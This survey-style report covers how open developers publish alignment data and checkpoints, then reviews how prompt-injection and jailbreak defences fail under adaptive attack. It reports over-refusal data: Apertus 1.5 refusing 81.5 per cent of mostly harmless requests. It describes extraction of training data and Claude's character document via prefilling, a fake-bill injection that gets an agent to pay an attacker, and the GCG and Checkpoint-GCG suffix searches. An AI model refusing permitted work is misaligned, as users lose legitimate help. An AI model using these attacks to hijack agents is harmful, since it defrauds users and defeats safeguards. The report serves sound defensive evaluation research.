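A model's alignment training can also be more open than the rest of its training. Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data is private, but published checkpoints from its own training stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists these checkpoints by name. Locai Labs, a British company, released all the data it used to align Jupiter-N-120B, although the base model's training data is only partly public. Anyone studying how these models learned to refuse has nearly as much to work with as they would for OLMo.

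### What a fully open developer publishes

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. For the smaller one, they published data and a checkpoint for every main stage.

| Stage of Apertus 1.5 8B | Public data | Public checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Every dataset, with its version and licence | Base |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 3.7 million text conversations, plus images and audio | SFT |
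| Reinforcement learning | 349,300 prompts | RL |
| Preference training | 242,688 prompts | DPO |
| Charter alignment | 8,354 safety prompts and the charter | Final model |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. Next, in preference training, the model learns from answers scored by another model. The last stage uses the Apertus charter, a public statement of the principles the model should follow. A judging model reads each reply alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. Training then moves the model towards the reply it would have given if it had seen that advice.

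The five checkpoints would take up about 80 gigabytes. The larger model has four checkpoints because it skipped the charter stage. Xu and colleagues also published their code, settings and instructions to the judge. Their charter stage took two hours on 128 chips, so repeating it would cost about $500 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for their own training.

Outsiders with checkpoints from each training stage can see when a behaviour appeared. Xu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless. It refused 3.6 per cent of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent by the end of training, and most of the increase came during preference training. Some of the requests do deserve a refusal, so the timing of the increase is more informative than the final figure. Only about 16,000 of the supervised fine-tuning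 conversations, or 0.4 per cent, were refusals or similar safety examples, which helps explain why the model refused so few requests after that stage.

Even this team withheld the criteria for its manual tests, which covered weapons, child sexual abuse and other subjects, because they could help malicious people. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data that shaped the judgments of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the judge in the last two stages, although they can run the model themselves.

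Ai2 is about equally open. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints from Olmo 3's base training, the finished model from each later stage, and the Dolci alignment datasets. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes this as releasing the entire "model flow" instead of only its end point. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy to download Apertus, but not to download the OLMo checkpoints listed in *Answering in the User's Variety*. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* added five small models with intermediate checkpoints, but these are base models with no alignment training.

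Outsiders can analyse a model in more detail when they have its alignment data as well as its weights. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used Ai2's public alignment data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. With only the finished model, researchers could observe the behaviour but would have to guess which examples caused it.

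Outsiders still have to take the developer's word that the published data produced the published weights. Zingg and colleagues explain that outsiders can't check this by retraining the model, because large training runs are not exactly repeatable and the result would have different weights. Someone with the full recipe but no checkpoints can therefore make similar checkpoints but can't recreate the originals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built models with up to a billion weights entirely from public parts, including OLMo 2's alignment data, and found that a jailbreak that worked on one model could fail on another whose base came from a separate pretraining run on the same kind of data.

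### Guessing from reports and public datasets

When a developer publishes less, outsiders can start from what other developers do. OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Apertus 1.5 all went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and some form of reinforcement learning, though not always in the same order. They also share data. Apertus took its preference-training prompts from Ai2's Dolci collection, its charter-stage prompts from a publicly available safety dataset by the company Gretel, and many of its mathematics problems from two other public collections. An outsider who knows only that a new open-weight model had "preference training" can therefore make a reasonable guess at the method and some of the data.

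This works less well for the largest companies, which can afford to write or buy their own data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred kinds of disclosure, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies scored in both years also did worse, including OpenAI, which lost 14 points, and Meta, which lost 29. Companies that release weights aren't necessarily open about the rest, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which do release them, averaged only 30.

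A model's behaviour also gives clues, but they are easy to misread. Some of Apertus 1.5's replies name another company as its maker. Xu and colleagues checked their alignment data and found no other company's identity there. They suspect the error came from chatbot-written text on the web, or from worked examples another model wrote for a public dataset. An outsider might instead conclude that the Swiss team had trained Apertus on that company's chatbot replies and left the name in.

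### Extracting the data from the finished model

A model will sometimes reproduce its training material. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain this material from models whose weights are public. Chat software puts special markers around each message so that the model can tell the user's words from its own. Developers usually introduce these markers in alignment training, so the model has seen them mostly next to alignment data. When Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a user's message, it wrote a question of the kind it had trained on and then answered it.

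They did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, which they chose because its 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples are public and they could check the results. They used a program that turns each text into a unit vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each extracted sample's score was the highest dot product of its vector with the vector of any real training example, and they counted the sample as memorised if it scored at least 0.95. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its answer but changed the wrong options in the multiple-choice list. That sample scored 0.986 on meaning but 0.699 on a letter-by-letter comparison, for which a common threshold is 0.9. They conservatively estimate that letter-by-letter matching misses at least nine-tenths of what an attacker can extract.

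Most of the samples may not have been copies. In a smaller trial of 1,000 samples, the average score was 0.892, which is below the threshold. Leaving out the user marker lowered the average only to 0.857. The model was most likely to reproduce examples that resembled material from earlier training or appeared in several versions.

The extracted data was still good enough to train on. Barbero and colleagues trained a base OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 filtered extracted samples instead of the original dataset. It scored 78 per cent on grade-school mathematics, against 74 for the model trained on the original data, but only 50 per cent against 66 on a test of following precise instructions. None of the eight benchmarks measured refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outsider could recover a model's safety training from extracted data. Safety examples may be as rare in the data as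 they were in Apertus's supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, a million samples would include about 4,300 of them, which might be enough to reveal the general policy.

The researchers could also extract data used in reinforcement learning. This surprised them, because this training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to repeat the questions. A model called Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training problems word for word. For some problems, training raised the probability that the model would write the question from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a millionfold increase.

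Given the same prompt, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B wrote plausible training examples, but nobody outside Alibaba can check them against the real data, so the table lists the alignment data of open-weight models as only partly inferable. The method doesn't work directly on closed models, because the company's software adds the markers and users can't normally send one by itself. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might find a way to fake the markers, but they didn't test this.

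The best-known extraction from a closed model yielded rules instead of examples. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for its system prompt, and some of the replies included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent such sections, but when Weiss regenerated the reply ten times, the text stayed the same except for one missing parenthesis (Willison, 2025). Invented text would normally vary more. Weiss then recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens that described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. It wasn't part of the system prompt. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*.

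Weiss used prefilling, which lets a customer write the first words of a reply that the model then continues. In later comments, Weiss wondered how one could tell from this method where the document began and ended. Anthropic published the full text in January 2026 as a constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic may have expanded the document in the meantime, so we can't tell from its length how much Weiss missed. OpenAI also publishes a document of this kind, called the Model Spec. Neither company has published the examples and scores it used to train its models to follow these written rules.

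### Leaks and theft

Weights can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on the web forum 4chan. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The LLaMA files were base models and the Mistral file was a finished model, so neither leak exposed the checkpoints in between.

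Known leaks are a weak guide to how often weights get out, because someone who steals a company's weights to use them has good reason to keep quiet, and the company may not notice. A leak is also permanent, since nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. Developers who think of old checkpoints as leftovers may guard them less carefully than final weights.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require companies to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these summaries leave out the practices, standards and reasoning that shape a dataset. Those omissions matter for alignment training because the recipe consists mostly of choices about which answers to reward. A summary might narrow an outsider's guesses by confirming that a company used a particular publicly available safety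 dataset, but it wouldn't include the company's own examples or scores, or the model's weights.

A summary of training data falls far short of full disclosure. For example, Apertus's developers published one in the European Commission's official format, but anyone who wanted to rebuild the training data would need the separate list they published, which identifies the exact version of each dataset they used.

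The law also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Zingg and colleagues note that once a dataset is public, anyone can search it for copyrighted or personal material and sue. They add that legal uncertainty has already made developers less willing to publish training data.

### What has stayed private

The developers of closed frontier models have kept their checkpoints, base and final weights, safety-classifier weights and nearly all of their alignment data private. Outsiders know the broad training method and, for some companies, the written rules, but they can't reconstruct a checkpoint from either. Extraction attacks recover text from a model, not earlier versions of its weights. An attacker who wanted a checkpoint of Claude or GPT would therefore need a leak, a theft or help from an employee. A test that gives attackers such a checkpoint assumes a breach that is not publicly known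 to have happened to those models, whereas anyone can download checkpoints of Apertus or OLMo.

The recipe is harder to keep secret than the checkpoints because people can remember it. Engineers who chose the data and settings for one company's model may later work for another company. Some of what they remember will go out of date as methods change, but it will still describe how the models already deployed when they left were trained.

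## How do defences fare when attackers know how they work?

Most defences do badly once attackers adapt to them. Researchers found this first with image recognition and again with language models. The attackers in these tests usually had more knowledge, more attempts and better feedback than the designers had allowed for, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from knowing the design.

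### The precedent in image recognition

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program misidentifies it. An attacker who has the program's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the answer, and keep making small adjustments until the answer changes.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know that a detector was in use. The second had the detector's weights. The third knew the detector's training method but had neither its weights nor the exact training data, so they trained a similar detector and attacked that. This attacker resembles someone who knows a language model's training recipe but has no checkpoints.

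Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors designed to catch altered images. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker with the weights, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted that detector as well, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10 per cent more.

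A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and that supposedly withstood attackers who had the weights. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which stopped the standard attack software but left the program just as easy to fool. Some cleaned up each image x with a step g that had no usable gradient. Since g(x) is nearly the same as x, an attacker can run g as normal but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. With this and similar techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

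The attacker knew everything except the random choices that some defences made while running, much as Kerckhoffs's enemy knows everything except the key. But keeping these choices secret didn't protect the program as a key would, because an attacker could average over many possible choices to find an image that fooled the program whichever ones were made.

The two remaining defences relied on adversarial training, in which the designer generates attacks during training and teaches the program to answer them correctly. The better one still classified 47 per cent of images correctly under attack.

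Almost no designers of defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The researchers sent their findings to all the designers, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

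Adversarial training has held up against attackers who know how it works. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

A defence is only as strong as its performance against the worst input an attacker could find. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines this worst case as the maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over every x′ in C(x), where f is the model, x is an input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs available to the attacker, and d measures how much the output changes. Any attack tries only some of these inputs, so the largest change it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. A mathematical proof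 can give an upper bound, but useful proofs are very hard to obtain for large language models.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks gives a particularly weak lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. A designer can also improve the score by training on those attacks, or on similar ones, without improving the worst case.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, the benchmark's stock injection is a direct request to the AI assistant to send money, hidden in a bill. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, deletes most of it. The adapted version looks like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payee's account has changed. No sentence in it reads as an instruction, so PIGuard lets it through and the assistant pays the attacker. Across their tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every stock injection but only 72 per cent of the adapted ones.

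A defence may also score zero because the attack fails against the underlying model even without it. When Nasr and colleagues tried the same stock attack on GPT-5 Mini with no defence, it never worked, so any defence added to that model would have scored zero. Their own search succeeded against the undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios.

Adapted attacks aren't always more successful, however. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the stock injection succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the adapted ones only 35 per cent, partly because Ma and colleagues required their program to write something new. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so a tester should count the better of the two.

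Researchers working on image models could check an attack by letting it change the image without limit. If it still failed, the attack itself was faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out that this check doesn't transfer to language models, because automated attacks on them often fail even with no limits on the text. A failed attack on a language model is therefore harder to interpret.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues warned that they expected the same mistakes with language models, and showed how to get around a new defence that came with a mathematical guarantee. The defence used a second model to check every stretch of a prompt and refused if any looked harmful. Its guarantee assumed that the prompt contained a harmful request, so the researchers replaced the request with a vague, innocent one and used an adversarial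 suffix to bring out the harmful answer.

### Twelve defences for language models

The largest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. Its fourteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped break the image defences. The group argued that language-model defences were being tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier, because most designers used fixed lists of prompts or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget.

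They cite Kerckhoffs for the assumptions that the attacker adapts to the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. The assumption about adaptation follows from his second requirement, since an enemy who has captured a system can study it. The assumption about computing power is less clearly his, because he asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, which implies an enemy with limited resources.

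The study defines three levels of access: white-box and two kinds of black-box. One kind of black-box attacker sees the model's scores for each possible next token as well as its reply, and the other sees only the reply. At every level the attack is a loop of four steps:

1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score them by how the defended system responds.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method for proposing new ones, and repeat.

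Four kinds of attacker ran this loop: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and humans. Gradient methods use the weights to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model practises on the defended system, and training rewards its better attempts. The attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example, and it received the method section of the paper describing the defence. The search method uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on a pool of past attempts.

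For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table shows the best automated result against each defence and, where they used the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of that benchmark's stock attack. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
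|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | – | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 5% | 96% |
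| Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | 28% | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Checks for a hidden string | – | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a neutral task | 0% | 89% |

A dash marks a defence that AgentDojo's stock attack doesn't apply to. The designers of most of the twelve defences originally reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's designers, for instance, reported 2 per cent.

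With no defence (the first row), search always succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the defences lowered that rate by 10 percentage points or less. PIGuard lowered it further, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent. The choice of model often made more difference than the defence. With prompt sandwiching, for example, search succeeded 95 per cent of the time against Gemini but 69 per cent against GPT-5 Mini, though the researchers expected a larger budget to raise the GPT-5 Mini figure.

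Other researchers had found similar weaknesses. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), researchers had achieved 100 per cent success against Circuit Breakers in an earlier test by making three changes to the attack that the defence's designers had used. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an early 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past eight injection defences more than half the time.

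### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a model, sometimes with a defence, with one AgentDojo task and one malicious goal. Participants wrote injections and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed them. The scoring favoured shorter successful injections to encourage participants to keep experimenting.

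The human participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent, using up to 800 queries on each. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario that the program attempted only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program.

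Most individual attempts failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4 per cent of submissions succeeded against MELON, compared with 11.1 per cent without it. But for several other combinations of model and defence, people succeeded more often with the defence than without it. With spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 29 to 44 per cent. Participants varied in skill and could submit as often as they liked, so the rates depend heavily on who attacked which system, and the defence probably didn't help the attackers.

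The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, so the study's most successful attackers, taken together, were uninformed. Nasr and colleagues still advise companies to give human red-teamers details of every defence in the system.

### Is a few days of computing a defence?

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They accept that cryptography also relies on attacks needing too much computing power, since anyone with enough of it could find an AES key. But they argue that a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours doesn't offer that kind of security.

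A day on 128 chips costs about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, whereas no amount of money would buy a search through all AES keys. Each extra bit of key also doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the defender, and designers of language-model defences have nothing comparable. Meta SecAlign's special training raised the median number of queries before a successful attack from 14, for the Llama model it was built on, to 37, which is the same proportional increase that 1.4 extra bits of key would add to a brute-force search.

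The search rarely used all 800 of its permitted queries, and its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. A critic therefore can't dismiss these results as achievable only with an unlimited budget.

Attackers outside the laboratory may get fewer queries and less feedback. A company can ban an account that sends a hundred obvious jailbreaks, and someone who plants an injection in a stranger's inbox may never find out why it failed. The search program used against the classifiers received their confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. Buying more chips wouldn't remove these limits on access and feedback.

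### Replications and defences that have held

The closest thing to a replication is a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues, which tested ten defences on five models. Their attacker was much weaker. It didn't know which defence was in use, saw only how often each injection succeeded, and had six rounds to improve it. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 28 per cent of the time against the PIGuard filter and 33 per cent against the DataFilter filter. The attacks were much less effective on newer models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time with no defence.

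Two of PIGuard's four designers, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, were among the researchers who reported its failure. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and was one of the fourteen researchers who broke it.

Ma and colleagues also argue that *The Attacker Moves Second* shows only that a defence is breakable in principle, and that its attacks relied on human help that other testers can't reproduce. The second complaint seems overstated, since Nasr and colleagues describe their search as running without human guidance and report the competition separately. A third, stronger criticism is that the study left out defences that restrict what an agent can do, so it tells us little about the kind of defence that has held up best. One such defence is CaMeL, which five of the study's fourteen authors had helped to design.

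The results of Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini fill part of that gap.

| Defence | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Progent limits which tools the agent may use for a given request. ROPE tracks where important details came from and blocks a payment, for example, if the account number came from an email instead of the user. ROPE looks like the best compromise in the table, although Ma and some of the same colleagues designed it. Progent's small effect on ordinary tasks didn't carry over to a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 47 to 7 per cent.

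Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the defence. These figures come from attackers who didn't, so they don't by themselves show that the three defences would survive full disclosure. The stronger evidence for CaMeL is its design, which doesn't depend on a secret. Progent is more exposed because it uses a language model to write and update its rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (LaunchSafe Research, 2026) says that Progent's designers attacked that model directly and reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent.

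### How much does knowing the design help?

Comparing a stock attack with an adaptive one doesn't isolate the effect of knowing how a defence works, because the adaptive attacker, who may know the design, also gets feedback and many more attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* varied knowledge separately for only one defence, MELON, where knowing the design raised the attack's success rate from 76 to 95 per cent. Image researchers had already begun to separate these factors. For example, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measured how nine defences responded as a black-box attacker grew stronger.

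In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues told their attacking program why each injection had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores. Its success rate fell from 28 to 23 per cent. The program had started writing text that passed the filter but no longer got the agent to do anything. Increasing the number of rounds from six to twelve raised the rate only to 31 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so such small differences may be due to chance. The experiment does suggest that extra information helps an attacker only if the attacker can use it.

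Knowing the user's task seems to help attackers little. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) cite Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows how the agent works, including its tools and prompt templates. They found that injections written to work across many requests did at least as well as injections written for one known request. Access to the target model mattered more. Injections developed on small public models didn't transfer to GPT-5, while a search that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

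Better attack software can also make up for not studying the defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each one needed tuning to its target. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that did some of this work. The agents started with more than 30 published attack algorithms, wrote new ones and tested them on three unrelated models, trying to make the models produce random tokens. Although the best new algorithm was not designed for Meta SecAlign, it succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier algorithm. It needed the model's weights and about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per attack, which a single modern AI chip can do in under an hour.

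These results suggest that knowing the design helps attackers most when a defence depends on a hidden detail, as MELON does. Against filters and protective prompts, attackers can often succeed without that knowledge by trying repeatedly and using the feedback. It is still unclear how much the knowledge helps against defences trained into the model. The attackers who broke StruQ and Circuit Breakers had read how these defences were trained, but nobody ran the same attacks without that knowledge. These attackers also didn't use copies of the model from before and during the training, which could show exactly what the training had changed.

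## What does a tester find with the training checkpoints in hand?

An attacker who has only the finished model faces its full defences. A tester inside the company can first attack a copy saved before alignment training, which is easy to fool, and then carry the attack through later checkpoints. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called Checkpoint-GCG. It succeeded on 88 per cent of prompts against SecAlign, a defence that had resisted nearly every attack its designers ran. The same search without checkpoints succeeded on 12 per cent.

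### Two defences trained into the model

Prompt injection exploits a weakness that early payphone networks also had, which is that control signals and user input share a channel. A 2600 Hz tone on the voice line meant that the caller had hung up, so people could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce the same tone. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to give language models a separate channel too.

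In StruQ, an ordinary program uses reserved marker tokens to put the developer's instruction and the untrusted data into separate sections, and deletes any copies of the markers from the data. Training then teaches the model to follow instructions only in the developer's section. Chen and colleagues left half of the training examples unchanged. They added a second instruction to the data in most of the rest, with a correct answer that ignored it. In about half of those, fake markers and a fake answer came before the second instruction, as if the model had already finished the first task.

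With the defence in place, no hand-written injection succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time on Llama 7B or Mistral 7B. The designers also attacked their own filter with markers that differed from the real ones by a space, a capital letter or a typo. These attacks succeeded up to 96 per cent of the time against an undefended model and at most 1 per cent of the time against the defended one. But GCG, an automated search that uses the model's weights, still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama, down from 97 per cent without the defence.

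In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) suspected that the cause was StruQ's training objective. Let x be a prompt that contains an injection, y₁ the answer to the legitimate instruction and y₂ the answer to the injected one. StruQ's training minimises −log p(y₁ | x), which makes the right answer more likely. But a language model can give so many answers that making one more likely does little to make a particular other one less likely. SecAlign therefore uses preference training, which uses both answers to move the model towards y₁ and away from y₂.

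The results were much better, with GCG's reported success rate against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B falling to zero. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the weights, the prompt format and the developer's instruction, and they concluded that the defence would generalise to "yet-to-come attacks". David Wagner, who had broken the image detectors with Carlini, helped design both defences. SecAlign later became the basis of Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

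### How GCG looks for a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method for writing jailbreaks. The designers of StruQ and SecAlign adapted it to prompt injection. In their tests and those of Yang and colleagues, the injected instruction is to print "Hacked", and the search adds a suffix to make the model obey. The suffix is 20 tokens long in the main experiments.

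Let p be the full prompt including the injected instruction, s the suffix, y* the target answer and θ the model's weights. GCG tries to find the suffix that maximises

f(s; θ) = log P(y* | p, s; θ),

the log-probability that the model gives the target answer. If the target has several tokens, f is the sum of their log-probabilities, each calculated with the earlier ones already in place.

With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible suffixes. That is far more than the number of AES keys, but as with the letter-swapping cipher, the number of possibilities says little about how hard the search is. A wrong AES key gives no hint of how close it was, whereas f rises as a suffix gets better. GCG uses this in a simple loop:

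1. Start with a placeholder suffix, usually a row of exclamation marks.
2. Use the gradient of f to shortlist replacements for single tokens.
3. Calculate f for each suffix on the shortlist and keep the best.
4. Repeat, typically for 500 steps.

The second step is the weak one because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change and replacing a token is a large change, so the shortlist is partly guesswork. To find out why GCG did so badly against SecAlign, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, compared it with a version that ignored the gradient. The two made almost the same progress on average.

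A search that improves a suffix one token at a time also depends heavily on where it starts. If no single replacement makes the target answer noticeably more likely, the search stalls, even if an excellent suffix exists elsewhere. A tester who sees only that GCG failed can't tell whether the model is robust or the search started in the wrong place.

### Following the training forward

Checkpoint-GCG changes only the starting point. Yang and colleagues retrained both defences from the designers' published code and data and saved checkpoints along the way. They then attacked the checkpoints in order:

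1. Run GCG on the model as it was before the defence training, starting from exclamation marks, until a suffix works.
2. Load the next selected checkpoint and start GCG from that suffix.
3. Search for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the suffix works or if 250 steps bring no real improvement.
4. Carry the best suffix forward to the next checkpoint, and continue until the final model.

Analysts of the AES candidates did something similar when they attacked ciphers with some of the rounds removed. Their attacks on six or seven rounds of Rijndael never extended to the full ten, but breaking SecAlign's early checkpoints usually led to a break of the finished model.

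In one run that Yang and colleagues print in full, most of the search steps were needed for the later checkpoints. The search took 55 steps to break the starting model and only 20 more to keep the suffix working through the next nine checkpoints. At six of those nine, the old suffix worked unchanged. The next twenty checkpoints took 3,070 steps, including 790 for the last one. Most of the suffix is gibberish, and nearly all of it changed during the run, but the words "output ONLY" remained throughout.

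Yang and colleagues chose their checkpoints by the size of the training gradient, which is largest where training changes the weights most. In an early comparison on ten prompts, the attack succeeded on nine with the 102 checkpoints chosen this way. With 49 checkpoints chosen at regular intervals, it succeeded on seven in about the same number of search steps. The difference is small, but the rule makes sense because a suffix is most likely to stop working where the model changes fastest.

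Checkpoints this close together are unusual outside a laboratory. The Apertus team published one for each main stage of its training, whereas this attack used about a hundred from a single stage. A developer who wants to run the attack must plan to save checkpoints often, especially near the start.

### What the attack found

The main test used 50 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of everyday requests. The table shows how well several attacks worked against Llama 3 8B defended with SecAlign.

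| Attack | Prompts broken, out of 50 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 3 | 6% |
| GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used | 6 | 12% |
| GCG, started from a suffix that worked on another prompt | 8 | 16% |
| GCG, replacing several tokens at a time | 8 | 16% |
| Checkpoint-GCG | 44 | 88% |

On Mistral 7B with the same defence, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

The second row is the most important control. An attack that works through a hundred models gets far more search steps than one that attacks a single model, and the extra steps might have explained its success. But when ordinary GCG had the same number of steps on each prompt, it succeeded on only three more prompts. With 50 prompts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 94 per cent for Checkpoint-GCG and from about 6 to 24 per cent for equal-step GCG, so the two rates are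 clearly different.

The third row rules out another explanation, that any suffix known to work would make a good starting point. Starting from a suffix that worked on a different prompt helped only a little. Starting from random tokens, or from the word "Hacked" repeated, didn't help at all.

All of these tests measure whether the model prints one harmless word. That makes success easy to check, but a real attacker would usually want something longer, such as a correctly formatted command to forward an email. Success rates might be lower for longer targets because the search has to get more tokens right.

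### An error in the original tests

Yang and colleagues also repeated the original tests with ordinary GCG and no checkpoints, and found higher success rates than the designers had reported.

| Defended model | Originally reported | Repeated on 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 6% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 1% | 18% |
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 4% | 42% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 15% | 88% |

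Yang and colleagues traced the gap to the original code, which formatted the prompt one way during GCG's search and another way when testing the result, so GCG tuned its suffixes for a prompt that the model never received in testing. They say this probably caused the low figures.

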